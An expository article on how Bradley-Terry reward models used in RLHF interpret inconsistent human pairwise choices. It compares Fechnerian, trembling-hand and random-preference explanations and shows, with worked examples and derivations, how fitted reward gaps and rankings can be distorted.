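# What reward models estimate when human choices are inconsistent

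## Inconsistent choices and three explanations of them

A person's choices are inconsistent when they choose differently between the same two options on different occasions. Psychologists and economists have documted this for more than seventy years, mostly with gambles for small sums of money. It now also matters in training AI systems, because developers ask people to compare pairs of AI outputs and use the answers to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each output a score used in training. Under the usual fitting formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores depends on how consistently people choose one output over the other. What the gap measures therefore depends on why people are inconsistent, and economists have three standard explanations.

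The simplest measure of inconsistency is the *reversal rate*, the share of repeated comparisons in which a person's second choice differs from the first. In *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (2010), Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues note that rates of 15 to 30 percent are not uncommon when experimenters repeat a choice between two lotteries within a short period. They cite an experiment, published by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in 1998, in which 92 people chose twice between the lotteries in each of 40 pairs. No pair had a plainly better option, and people reversed themselves in 676 of 3,680 cases, or 18.4 percent. Someone who independently picks a favored option with probability c each time will reverse with probability 2c(1 − c), so a person who picks the favorite nine times in ten would have an expected reversal rate of 18 percent.

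Some of the inconsistency could come from how experiments are run, because researchers usually shuffle the order of their questions and people judge an option partly by what they have just seen. To test this, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, gave 166 people the same 50 pairs of gambles four times, in orders that matched between some rounds and differed between others. Participants never learned how any gamble turned out. After excluding 11 inattentive participants and three pairs used as attention checks, the researchers found that 80.7 percent of repeated choices agreed, so about 19 percent were reversals. Matching the order made no detectable difference, which suggests that most of the variation arises within the person. The reversal rate also varies with conditions. People became more consistent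 with practice and less consistent as the repetitions moved further apart, and in an earlier experiment with a larger version of the same set of gambles, only about 10 percent of choices reversed between adjacent rounds.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Reward models are part of a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt with two candidate answers and marks the better one, and fit the reward model to these marks. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is now one part of a longer training process that also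 includes imitating example answers and practicing on tasks with checkable solutions. Developers use it particularly for qualities that people recognize more easily than they can specify, such as tone and style.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer A a score r(A) and assumes that people choose A over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair considered alone, the size of the best-fitting gap between the scores depends entirely on how often people choose the less popular answer. If people choose A nine times in ten, the best-fitting gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If they choose A 99 times in a hundred, it is ln 99, or about 4.6. If nobody ever chose B, no finite gap would fit best, because a larger one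 would always fit slightly better.

### Three stages of a choice

Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, divide a choice into three stages. A person selects a preference, calculates the value of each option according to that preference, and acts on the result. Each of the standard accounts puts randomness at a different stage. Let p and q be the two options and V(p) the value of p to the person, written V(p, z) when it depends on the person's state of mind z.

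The *random-preference account* puts the randomness in the selection of a preference. On each occasion the person is in some state of mind ẑ, a random draw from the states that person is liable to, and chooses p when

V(p, ẑ) − V(q, ẑ) > 0.

Loomes and colleagues give the example of someone who feels optimistic and impulsive on one occasion and cautious on another, with a slightly different preference function for each mood. The person values both options using the function drawn for that occasion. Every choice is correct according to that function, so the account involves no mistakes.

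On the *Fechnerian account* the preference stays fixed and the calculation goes wrong. The person chooses p when

V(p) − V(q) + ε > 0,

where ε is a random error centered on zero. People may misjudge either option, or both, in which case ε is the difference between two separate errors. Its typical size is the *noise scale*. A small error is enough to overturn a small difference in value, so a person reverses close pairs more often than distant ones. There is a great deal of evidence for some such pattern. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, review studies in which people compared the lengths of lines, the brightness of lights or the number of dots in a cloud, and erred more when the two were harder to tell apart. Lottery choices behave similarly.

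In the *trembling-hand account*, also known as the constant-error model, errors affect neither the person's preference nor their calculation. The person knows which option is better and takes it with probability 1 − ω. With probability ω, the *tremble rate*, they choose at random. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) formally defines this random choice as giving every available option an equal chance, so with two options, half of all trembles land on the better one and the probability of a wrong choice is ω/2. The difference V(p) − V(q) only determines which option is better, so a person is as likely to choose wrongly when the options differ greatly in value as when they are nearly equal.

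The Fechnerian account is by far the oldest. In *Elemente der Psychophysik* (1860), the German physicist Gustav Fechner investigated how reliably people can tell two weights or two brightnesses apart. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone extended the idea to things that have no physical measure in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He assumed that the impression an object makes varies from moment to moment around a stable average. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak set out the random-preference alternative in *Stochastic Models of Choice Behavior* (1963), and Loomes and Sugden revived it for choices between lotteries in *Incorporating a Stochastic Element into Decision Theories* (1995). David Harless and Colin Camerer brought the tremble into this literature in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories* (1994) because a single constant error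 rate let them compare rival theories of risky choice on data from more than twenty earlier studies.

The term *random utility model* covers any model in which the chosen option maximizes a utility with a random part. This includes both random preferences and Fechnerian models whose errors attach to the options, but authors often use the term for only one of the two, which can mislead readers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues mean a fixed utility plus an error term, whereas Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, mean preferences that change over time. The three explanations can also be combined, as Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden did by adding a small tremble to each of the other two.

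### One rater, told three ways

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to sleep better. One answer is a single sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark room. The other is thorough, with steps for tonight, habits for the longer term and advice on when to see a doctor. A rater compares the two on many well-spaced occasions and picks the thorough answer nine times in ten.

In the Fechnerian explanation, the rater has a settled preference for the thorough answer but has to weigh both answers afresh each time. One time in ten, the rater skims past the most useful step or is too impressed by the neatness of the single sentence, and chooses the short answer, which is a mistake by the rater's own standards. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, the thorough answer is better by about 2.2 times the scale of that distribution.

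The inconsistency could instead come from a trembling hand. The rater never doubts that the thorough answer is better, but loses attention on one occasion in five and clicks at random. Half of those clicks land on the thorough answer, so one choice in ten is wrong. The tremble rate ω is 0.2. We can't tell from the choices how much better the thorough answer is, because any advantage, large or tiny, would give the same record.

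On the random-preference account, none of the rater's choices is a mistake. In nine moods out of ten, the rater thinks a poor sleeper needs a full plan. In the tenth, the rater wants something usable at a glance, and the short answer really is better by that standard. The nine-in-ten figure is the share of moods that favor the thorough answer, and it doesn't measure how strongly any of them favors it.

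All three raters have an expected reversal rate of 18 percent, and a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the choices of any of them would converge on the same gap of 2.2. Collecting more judgments of this pair would not separate the accounts, but changing the pair might. Suppose the rater compares the thorough answer with a copy that has one misspelled word. This is a *dominance pair*, in which every reasonable preference favors the same option. With random preferences alone, the rater would choose the clean copy every time. A trembling rater would still reverse 18 percent of the time. A Fechnerian rater whose errors were as large as before would reverse almost half the time, because the two answers have nearly the same value. Loomes and colleagues make the same point with money. An even chance of €20 or five cents is better than an even chance of €20 or nothing, whatever one's attitude to risk,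 yet on a Fechnerian account random error can easily outweigh the five cents.

### Inconsistency on purpose

Some economists think that people vary their choices because they want to. Mark Machina proposed in 1985 that a person torn between two options may prefer a mixture of them to either one alone, and can approximate the mixture by alternating between them. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this idea with 80 participants, who chose between lotteries and were paid for one randomly selected round. When repetitions of a question were far apart, 90 percent of the participants changed their answer at least once, which any of the explanations would allow. But 71 percent also varied their answers when the same question came three times in a row and they had been warned that it would. Moods and judgments should hardly change within a minute, and most of those who varied in this condition said afterwards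 that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge their bets. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that the experiment does not fully exclude random preferences, since a person's preferences might be redrawn even between consecutive questions.

The case for deliberate mixing as the general explanation has weakened since. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalyzed these data and found that closeness in value accounted well for the inconsistency between distant repetitions. The original lottery pairs had been either very close or very far apart, so simply labeling them "hard" or "easy" had hidden the effect. In their own experiment, they offered participants an explicit way to randomize, and the mixtures people selected did not match the proportions in their repeated choices. In a further experiment, participants took a coin flip only 4.5 percent of the time when it cost money, and 165 of 221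 never did. Some people do like to randomize when offered the option, but this seems to explain rather little about why people reverse themselves on questions they do not expect to see again.

### Inconsistency within a person, disagreement between people

All of this concerns one person at a time. Different people also choose differently from one another, and in pooled data the two kinds of variation look alike. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) separates them explicitly: one source of randomness is preference heterogeneity, where different people make different choices in the same problem, and the other is variation in the choices of a single person. (The paper labels the second source "random preferences" even when it consists of mistakes, a much wider use of the phrase than the random-preference account allows.)

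Suppose 100 raters each compare the two answers about sleep once, and 90 choose the thorough one. Each rater might be like the one above, who would choose it nine times in ten, or 90 of them might always choose the thorough answer while the other ten always choose the short one. To tell these cases apart, the developers would have to ask everyone again. They should see about 18 reversals in the first case and none in the second. The random-preference formula has the same form in both cases, since ẑ can stand for the mood of one rater or the identity of a rater picked from the group.

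The distinction matters for improving the data, because closer attention from each rater might reduce misjudgments and slips but would not change the choices of ten people who sincerely prefer short answers. The standard procedure that Lambert describes does not distinguish between these cases. Each record consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, and the score has no term for the rater. The Bradley-Terry model would again converge on a gap of 2.2 when fitted to either crowd, even though every individual in one of them was consistent.

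## What the Bradley-Terry formula assumes

Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928 as a way to rank chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen derivations, from theories of sensation to a proof that it is the simplest formula with certain sensible properties. The derivation most relevant to reward models is the random utility model, in which a person compares two noisy impressions. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) presents this model as the standard basis for fitting rewards.

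### The formula as a model of noisy judgment

Suppose answer A has a fixed value r(A) to a rater, but the rater's impression of it on a given occasion is

U(A) = r(A) + g(A),

where g(A) is a random error. The rater forms an impression of B in the same way, with a separate error g(B), and chooses the answer that makes the better impression. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the two errors are independent and each has a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. A standard Gumbel error falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)).

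Write a for exp(r(A)) and b for exp(r(B)). The impression of A then falls below x with probability exp(−a·exp(−x)), and the impression of B with probability exp(−b·exp(−x)). For A to win, its impression must take some value x while the impression of B falls below x. Multiplying the density of A's impression at x by the probability that B's is lower, and adding up over all x, gives

P(A over B) = ∫ a·exp(−x)·exp(−a·exp(−x))·exp(−b·exp(−x)) dx.

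The last two factors combine into exp(−(a + b)·exp(−x)). If the a in front were a + b, the whole expression would be the density of another Gumbel variable, and the integral would equal 1. The integral is therefore a/(a + b), and dividing top and bottom by a gives

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Hamilton and colleagues trace a psychological argument for the Gumbel distribution to a 1967 paper by Thompson and Singh. Suppose an impression results from many small stimuli. If the person averages them, the impression follows a normal distribution, as Thurstone assumed. If only the strongest stimulus counts, the impression follows a Gumbel distribution in many common cases. The choice between the two distributions usually makes little difference, because the fitted models are very similar.

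This derivation makes Bradley-Terry a Fechner model. *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness* (Ryan, 2017) defines a Fechner model as one in which the probability of choosing a over b is F(u(a) − u(b)), where u is a utility function and F is a function that never decreases and satisfies F(x) + F(−x) = 1. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which F is the logistic function. In the Fechnerian account above, the error ε in the rater's comparison is then the difference between two Gumbel errors, which has a logistic distribution.

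The formula also requires the same noise scale for every pair. Let v(A) be the value of A in some fixed unit, and let s be the scale of the Gumbel errors in that unit. The choice probability is then σ((v(A) − v(B))/s). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which doubling s, which has the same effect as halving every difference in value, lowers the rate of correct judgments on a pair from 90 percent to 75 percent. The usual formula contains no s because r already stands for v/s. This works only if the same s applies to every comparison, whether the rater is comparing two jokes or two explanations of a tax rule.

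### The same formula from changing tastes

The algebra would be the same if g(A) were a passing taste instead of a mistake. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model that recommends dinner recipes. How much a person likes a recipe is its base appeal plus a personal taste drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Everyone picks the recipe they like best, so nobody makes a mistake, and the logistic formula still gives the choice probabilities. The economist Daniel McFadden writes in Access Magazine that he developed the version of the formula for more than two options from the same idea, that a distribution of tastes produces choice probabilities.

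*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) uses the same Gumbel terms but calls them biases. Its model assumes that every answer has a true utility and that each annotator misjudges it in their own way. Both papers describe differences between people, but g(A) could equally represent one rater's mood or misreading on a particular day.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats all of these cases as *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Its examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week and random errors in judging utility. The same equations apply to all of them because the fitted scores depend only on how often people choose each answer over each of the others.

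The interpretations have different implications for dominance pairs, such as the thorough answer and its misspelled copy. The formula predicts nearly even choices for these pairs, which changing but reasonable tastes cannot produce. Noisy judgment could in principle, but only if the rater misjudged the two copies independently. That is doubtful, since a rater who is too impressed by a passage in one copy will probably be just as impressed by it in the other.

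Random errors and changing moods can also produce different patterns when one person makes several linked choices. Suppose a rater compares three answers of equal value, two at a time. If the rater makes fresh errors in every comparison, there are eight equally likely patterns of results, and two of them are circular: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or the reverse. The rater's choices should therefore be circular a quarter of the time. If one mood lasts through all three comparisons, the choices follow a single ranking and are never circular. Over many occasions, each pair still splits evenly in both cases, so the frequencies for separate pairs are identical. The absence of circles does not establish that a mood lasted, because a rater who misjudges an answer once and remembers the impression will also avoid them. Ordinary training data rarely allow this test because, as Sun and colleagues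 point out, each answer typically appears in only one comparison.

### What the frequencies determine

If the formula is true and the data are unlimited, the observed frequencies give the choice probability for each pair, and the log-odds of that probability equal the reward gap. Adding 10 to every reward would leave all the gaps unchanged, so the rewards are identified only up to an added constant. Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own constant. These comparisons therefore can't determine whether an answer with a reward of 3 on one prompt is better than an answer with a reward of 2 on another.

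Choices determine reward gaps only relative to the noise scale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows this by multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same positive factor, which changes no choice probability. A gap of 2.2 could therefore come from a large difference in value that the rater judges poorly or a small difference that the rater judges well.

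The formula also ties the pairs together. If people choose A over B nine times in ten and B over C nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 in each case. Reward gaps add, so odds multiply, and the odds of choosing A over C must be 81 to 1, or 98.8 percent. More generally, the gaps cancel when we go around any cycle:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The log-odds must therefore sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that, conversely, if they do and the comparisons connect all the options, then some set of scores fits the formula. We can find these scores by giving one option a score of zero and adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons to each of the others. All chains to the same option give the same score because the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle.

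This condition is much stricter than having a consistent ranking. Suppose a trembling-hand rater ranks A above B above C and has a tremble rate of 0.2. The rater picks the better answer 90 percent of the time in all three pairs. Given that rate for A over B and B over C, the formula requires 98.8 percent for A over C. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 2.2 + 2.2 − 2.2 = 2.2 instead of zero. The formula can fit any single pair, but the trembling-hand account contradicts it once there are three options. Normally distributed errors break the condition too, but only slightly, since the same two 90 percent rates would imply 99.5 percent for A over C. Xing also finds violations in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare language models.

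### Fitting by win rates

Developers fit the formula whether or not the cycle condition holds, so it helps to know what the fitting procedure does to the data. Let n(A, B) be the share of all comparisons that are between A and B, and let p(A, B) be the share of those that A wins. The procedure looks for the scores that maximize the average log-probability of the recorded choices, which is the sum over all pairs of

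n(A, B) · [p(A, B) ln σ(r(A) − r(B)) + p(B, A) ln σ(r(B) − r(A))].

The slope of ln σ(x) is 1 − σ(x). If we raise r(A) slightly, the total therefore changes at the rate

Σ_B n(A, B) · [p(A, B) − σ(r(A) − r(B))],

where the sum runs over all the opponents of A. At the maximum this rate must be zero for every answer. In other words, the number of wins that the fitted model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had. Hamilton and colleagues call this the retrodictive criterion. It constrains each answer's total and leaves the individual pairs free, so the model can overestimate an answer's chances against one opponent and underestimate them against another. (The equality is exact only if every answer can have its own score. A neural network that computes scores from the text can only come close.)

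Bradley-Terry predictions for individual pairs can be far off, as the misspelled copy shows. Suppose a rater with random preferences compares three answers equally often: the clean thorough answer, the misspelled copy and the short answer. In nine moods out of ten, the rater prefers both thorough versions to the short answer, and in every mood the rater prefers the clean copy to the misspelled one. If the data contained only comparisons between the clean and misspelled copies, the best-fitting score gap would be infinite. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* analyzes this problem. With all three pairs, the gap is finite because the short answer sometimes beats the clean copy and sometimes loses to the misspelled one. The average win rates are 95 percent for the clean copy, 45 percent for the misspelled copy and 10 percent for the short answer, and the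 scores that reproduce them are about 3.9, 1.5 and 0. One misspelled word lowers the score by 2.4 points, more than the gap between the misspelled copy and the short answer, even if the rater never cares much about spelling. The model also predicts that the clean copy will beat the short answer 98 percent of the time and the misspelled copy will beat it 82 percent of the time, but the true figure for both is 90 percent.

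If every pair appears equally often, the win-rate condition implies that the fitted scores rank answers by average win rate, also called the *Borda count*. Suppose A has a higher fitted score than B. The model then gives A a better chance than B of beating any third answer, and a better than even chance of beating B itself. A therefore has the higher predicted average win rate, and since predicted and actual totals match, it also has the higher actual one.

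Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for any kind of hidden context, assuming that developers choose pairs uniformly at random. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) gives a short proof of the same result for finite data and warns that it may fail if some pairs appear more often than others. One part of the argument, that higher scores go with higher predicted average win rates, holds for any strictly increasing curve, as *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes. But the exact match between predicted and actual wins depends on the logistic curve, because other curves give some pairs more weight in the fitting condition. When raters differ, the order of the fitted scores need not match average utility even with unlimited data, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) emphasizes.

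### When no set of scores fits

If the log-odds do not sum to zero around some cycle, no scores can reproduce all the choice probabilities. The fitted scores still converge as the data grow, because the fitting objective has a single peak. The scores at that peak are called the *limiting reward*.

Xing shows that the limiting reward has a simple form when all the choices are close to even. Near zero, the logistic function is almost a straight line, σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4. Let ℓ(A, B) be the true log-odds of choosing A over B. Replacing both the true and the predicted probabilities in the win-rate condition with this approximation gives, for every answer A,

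Σ_B n(A, B) · [ℓ(A, B) − (r(A) − r(B))] = 0.

This is the condition for minimizing the sum over all pairs of

n(A, B) · [ℓ(A, B) − (r(A) − r(B))]²,

which is a weighted least-squares problem. The limiting reward is thus the set of scores whose gaps come closest to the true log-odds, with greater weight on the pairs that appear more often. Geometrically, it is a projection: the part of the log-odds that scores can represent survives and the circular remainder disappears. If no log-odds exceed ε in size, the approximation is off by an amount of order ε³.

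The projection can put the options in the wrong order. Xing gives an example with three candidates whose true rewards are A = 2, B = 1 and C = 0. The rater notices some differences more easily than others, so the log-odds for each pair are the true gap times an attention multiplier. For a Fechnerian rater, this means the noise scale varies between pairs. Perhaps B and C have the same layout, which makes it easy to see that B is better, while A's strengths only become clear on careful reading.

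| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log-odds | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

The rater favors the better candidate in every pair, so A wins a majority against both B and C. But the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε instead of zero. If the three pairs appear equally often, least squares spreads this mismatch evenly, moving each fitted gap by 5ε/3. The gap between A and B falls from ε to −2ε/3. With C's reward set to zero, the limiting rewards are 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B, so B outranks A.

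Win rates help explain the reversal. Xing reports that the exact solution still has the same order at ε = 0.4. At that value, A beats each of the others 59.9 percent of the time. B wins 40.1 percent of its comparisons with A and 88.1 percent of those with C, for an average of 64.1 percent. The exact scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, which scores higher because its advantage over C is so easy to see.

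The result also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. When choices are close to even, A would return to first place if the pair A and B appeared more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, even though the rater's preferences and attention stayed the same. If the formula were true, changing the mix of pairs would not affect the limiting reward, as long as the comparisons still connected all the options.

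Xing counts the reversal as an error because A is better by assumption. On the random-preference account, though, nearly the same frequencies could come from a rater who ranks the candidates A, B, C in 60 percent of moods, B, C, A in 28 percent and C, B, A in 12 percent. This rater would choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent and B over C 88 percent. A is the worst option in 40 percent of moods and B is never the worst, so putting B first would be a sensible compromise. Whether the fit is wrong therefore depends on why the rater is inconsistent.

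### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that reward models do not need accurate gaps between rewards. They reason that a reward model is for finding good answers, so it only needs to learn the true reward up to any transformation that preserves order. This is clearly right for some uses. If a language model writes 20 answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score, stretching or squeezing the scores does not change which answer they keep. Sun and colleagues conclude that Bradley-Terry is one option among several, and they propose an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an answer will win its comparison. If only order matters, much of the uncertainty about what reward gaps mean is harmless.

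The argument first depends on the fitted model ranking answers in the right order. Sun and colleagues assume that raters choose the better answer more reliably as the true gap between two answers widens, and that nothing else affects this reliability. If all pairs are sampled equally, Bradley-Terry then gives the correct order in the limit, even if the logistic curve is wrong. A better answer wins most of its comparisons with a worse one and does at least as well against any other answer, so it has the higher average win rate. The same reasoning covers the trembling hand, where reliability is the same at every gap. This substantially supports their view, because the order can be correct even when the estimated gaps are badly distorted.

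Xing's example violates their assumption. The true gap between A and B is 1, as is the gap between B and C, but the rater is far more reliable when comparing B and C. The proposed classifier would not solve the problem, because it learns each answer's average chance of winning, which is higher for B.

Uneven sampling can also produce the wrong ranking when the assumption holds or nearly holds. Suppose a trembling-hand rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst, and developers compare only A with D, C with D, and B with C. The better answer wins 90 percent of the time in each comparison. Bradley-Terry fits these data perfectly with scores of 0 for D, 2.2 for both A and C, and 4.4 for B. A scores well below B, even though A is better, because the two were never compared directly. Collecting more of the same three comparisons would not correct the error. A rater whose reliability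 rose very slightly with the gap would produce almost the same scores. Real reward models are trained on similarly sparse comparisons and rely on similarities between texts to fill in the rest.

Even a correct order may not be enough for training. In the standard method, which Xu and colleagues write out, developers adjust the language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Stretching all the gaps between scores makes the penalty matter less, and stretching only some of them changes which improvements outweigh it.

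*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the spacing of the scores also affects how fast training goes. The speed depends on the variance of the reward across the answers that the language model is likely to give. If this variance is low, the model gets little indication of which way to change. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance multiplies this lower bound by ten. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly and still train a language model arbitrarily slowly. One that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly can do much better, for instance if it scores one excellent answer far above the rest and puts all the others in reverse order.

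The proof comparing accurate and inaccurate reward models assumes a simplified language model, with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, and exact calculations where real training uses samples. But Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with ordinary language models of up to 8 billion parameters, after normalizing the scores so that differences in scale could not explain it. In some cases, training on an imperfect reward model with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

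## Fechnerian error: reward gaps measured in units of noise

The spacing of reward scores affects training, so it matters whether that spacing corresponds to anything in the rater's judgment. On the Fechnerian account it does, because people make fewer mistakes as the difference in value between two options grows. How often a person reverses a choice therefore shows how far apart the two options are in value, relative to the size of that person's errors.

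### What mistakes show about distance

Two raters who never make mistakes could value answers A, B and C differently, one at 3, 2 and 0 and the other at 3, 0.1 and 0. Both would always choose A over B, B over C and A over C. No number of comparisons could distinguish these raters, because error-free choices depend only on the order of the values.

Now suppose that both raters make logistic errors with a noise scale of 1. The first chooses A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 88 percent of the time. The second chooses A over B 95 percent of the time and B over C 52 percent of the time. The order is the same as before, but an observer can now see that B is fairly close to A for the first rater and almost level with C for the second.

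In general, if a person chooses the better option with probability p, the gap in value is ln(p/(1 − p)) times the noise scale. The expected reversal rate falls as the gap widens:

| True gap, in noise scales | Better answer chosen | Expected reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 47% |
| 1 | 73% | 39% |
| 2 | 88% | 21% |
| 4 | 98% | 4% |

If the noise shrinks toward zero while the values stay the same, every choice probability approaches zero or one. The choices then reflect only the sign of the difference in value, as Wilcox (2008) points out in *Stochastically more risk averse*. A very large gap has a similar effect. A rater makes about one mistake in 400 comparisons when the gap is six noise scales and about one in 1,100 when it is seven, so even a thousand comparisons would barely distinguish the two gaps.

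The distances also depend on the assumed shape of the errors. If the gap that produces 73 percent agreement is one unit, a pair with 99.9 percent agreement is 6.9 units apart with logistic errors but only 5.0 with normal errors. The Fechner models that Ryan defines even allow a curve that is flat near zero. A person would then choose evenly between two options of slightly different value, and no record of choices would reveal the difference.

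### When the noise scale varies

Suppose a rater compares two short birthday messages and, separately, two long summaries of a lease. In both pairs, the better text is worth 1 more to the rater. The messages are easy to judge, with a noise scale of 1, while the summaries have a noise scale of 4. The rater picks the better message with probability σ(1), or 73 percent, and the better summary with probability σ(1/4), or 56 percent. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these choices gives a reward gap of 1 for the messages and 0.25 for the summaries.

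Both numbers are correct as gaps in units of noise, but they don't show that the better summary is only a quarter as much of an improvement as the better message. Even if the summaries differed by 3 in true value, their fitted gap would be 0.75, still below the gap between the messages. The order of the answers to each prompt is correct as long as all pairs for that prompt share a noise scale. If the scale also varies between those pairs, the order can be wrong too, as it was in Xing's example with three candidates.

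The noise scale can also change over time. In the experiment by Spicer and colleagues, people became more consistent as they repeated the same choices between gambles. On a Fechnerian reading, their judgment may have become less noisy. A model fitted to the later rounds would then estimate larger gaps between the same gambles, even though nobody's values had changed.

People also differ in how noisy their judgments are. Xing analyzes an experiment by Gabriela Tavares and colleagues in which 25 participants made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, each time choosing the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap was known. One extra step of difference between the bars raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, a sixfold range. At a gap of one step, the first would be correct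 61 percent of the time and the second 94 percent. A range this large makes it risky to assume a common noise scale for all raters, although judging angles is not the same as judging answers.

Pooling raters with different noise levels distorts the reward gaps even if they all have the same values. The pooled choices don't follow the logistic formula, even when each rater's choices follow it exactly. Suppose half the raters have a noise scale of 1 and the other half a scale of 4. Together they choose the better answer 65 percent of the time when the true gap is 1, and 86 percent of the time when it is 4. The log-odds are 0.60 and 1.79, so a gap four times as large looks only three times as large.

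### Close answers and hidden differences

Xing's attention model describes this variation more generally. It gives the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

log-odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in reward that the rater would find after weighing all the relevant information by the intended criterion. The factor β, which is never negative, is the attention multiplier from the three-candidate example. The *default* η is a pull toward one answer that does not depend on Δ, such as a habit of choosing the first answer or a liking for familiar formatting. Without a default, β is one divided by the noise scale. A default goes beyond the Fechnerian account defined so far, in which errors center on zero and favor neither option.

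The formula comes from *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the cost of gathering information. Let κ be the cost of a unit of information, u(1) and u(0) the payoffs from choosing each answer, and π(1) and π(0) the overall shares of choices that go to each. If the rater pays some attention but not enough to be certain, the log-odds given the actual evidence are

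ln(π(1)/π(0)) + (u(1) − u(0))/κ.

The first term corresponds to the default and 1/κ to the attention multiplier, so a difference in payoff affects the choice less when it is harder to investigate. Xing treats this result as motivation for the attention model, not a strict derivation of it, because the frequencies in real data average over many possible states of the evidence.

A nearly even split can therefore arise in several ways. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden. One answer might contain a subtle factual error that takes ten minutes to check, for example. Each of the following situations would lead a rater to choose answer A 56 percent of the time:

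| Situation | Reward gap Δ | Attention β | Default η | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are close in value | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A is much better, but the difference is hard to see | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A is worse, but its format is more appealing | −1 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The fitted Bradley-Terry gap is 0.25 in all three cases. That is right for the first case and too small for the second, and it has the wrong sign for the third. Xing is most concerned about hidden differences, because a fluent but misleading answer may have a serious flaw that few raters notice.

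The experiment with tilted bars suggests that defaults can be large. At a given true gap, each extra second a participant spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it. This is nearly as large as the effect of one full step in the angle, which averaged 1.14. But the longer look may not have caused the choice, because people may look longer at a bar they are already inclined to choose.

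Defaults can also go unnoticed because they may fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. Suppose raters like concise answers, which adds b(A) to the appeal of each answer A. If attention is the same for all pairs, the scores βR(A) + b(A), where R(A) is the true reward, reproduce every choice probability. The log-odds sum to zero around every cycle, and nothing in the fit indicates that the scores mix reward with a preference for brevity.

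### Why choices alone cannot separate the terms

Xing proves that no analysis of the choices alone can separate reward, attention and default unless it makes further assumptions. Take any set of choice frequencies strictly between zero and one, and let ℓ(A, B) be the log-odds for each pair. Now pick any rewards v and any attention multipliers β(A, B), and set the defaults to

η(A, B) = ℓ(A, B) − β(A, B) · (v(A) − v(B)).

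The model then reproduces all the frequencies exactly. One could reverse the ranking and still fit the data by attributing every majority to a default. Neither a larger data set nor a more flexible reward model would help.

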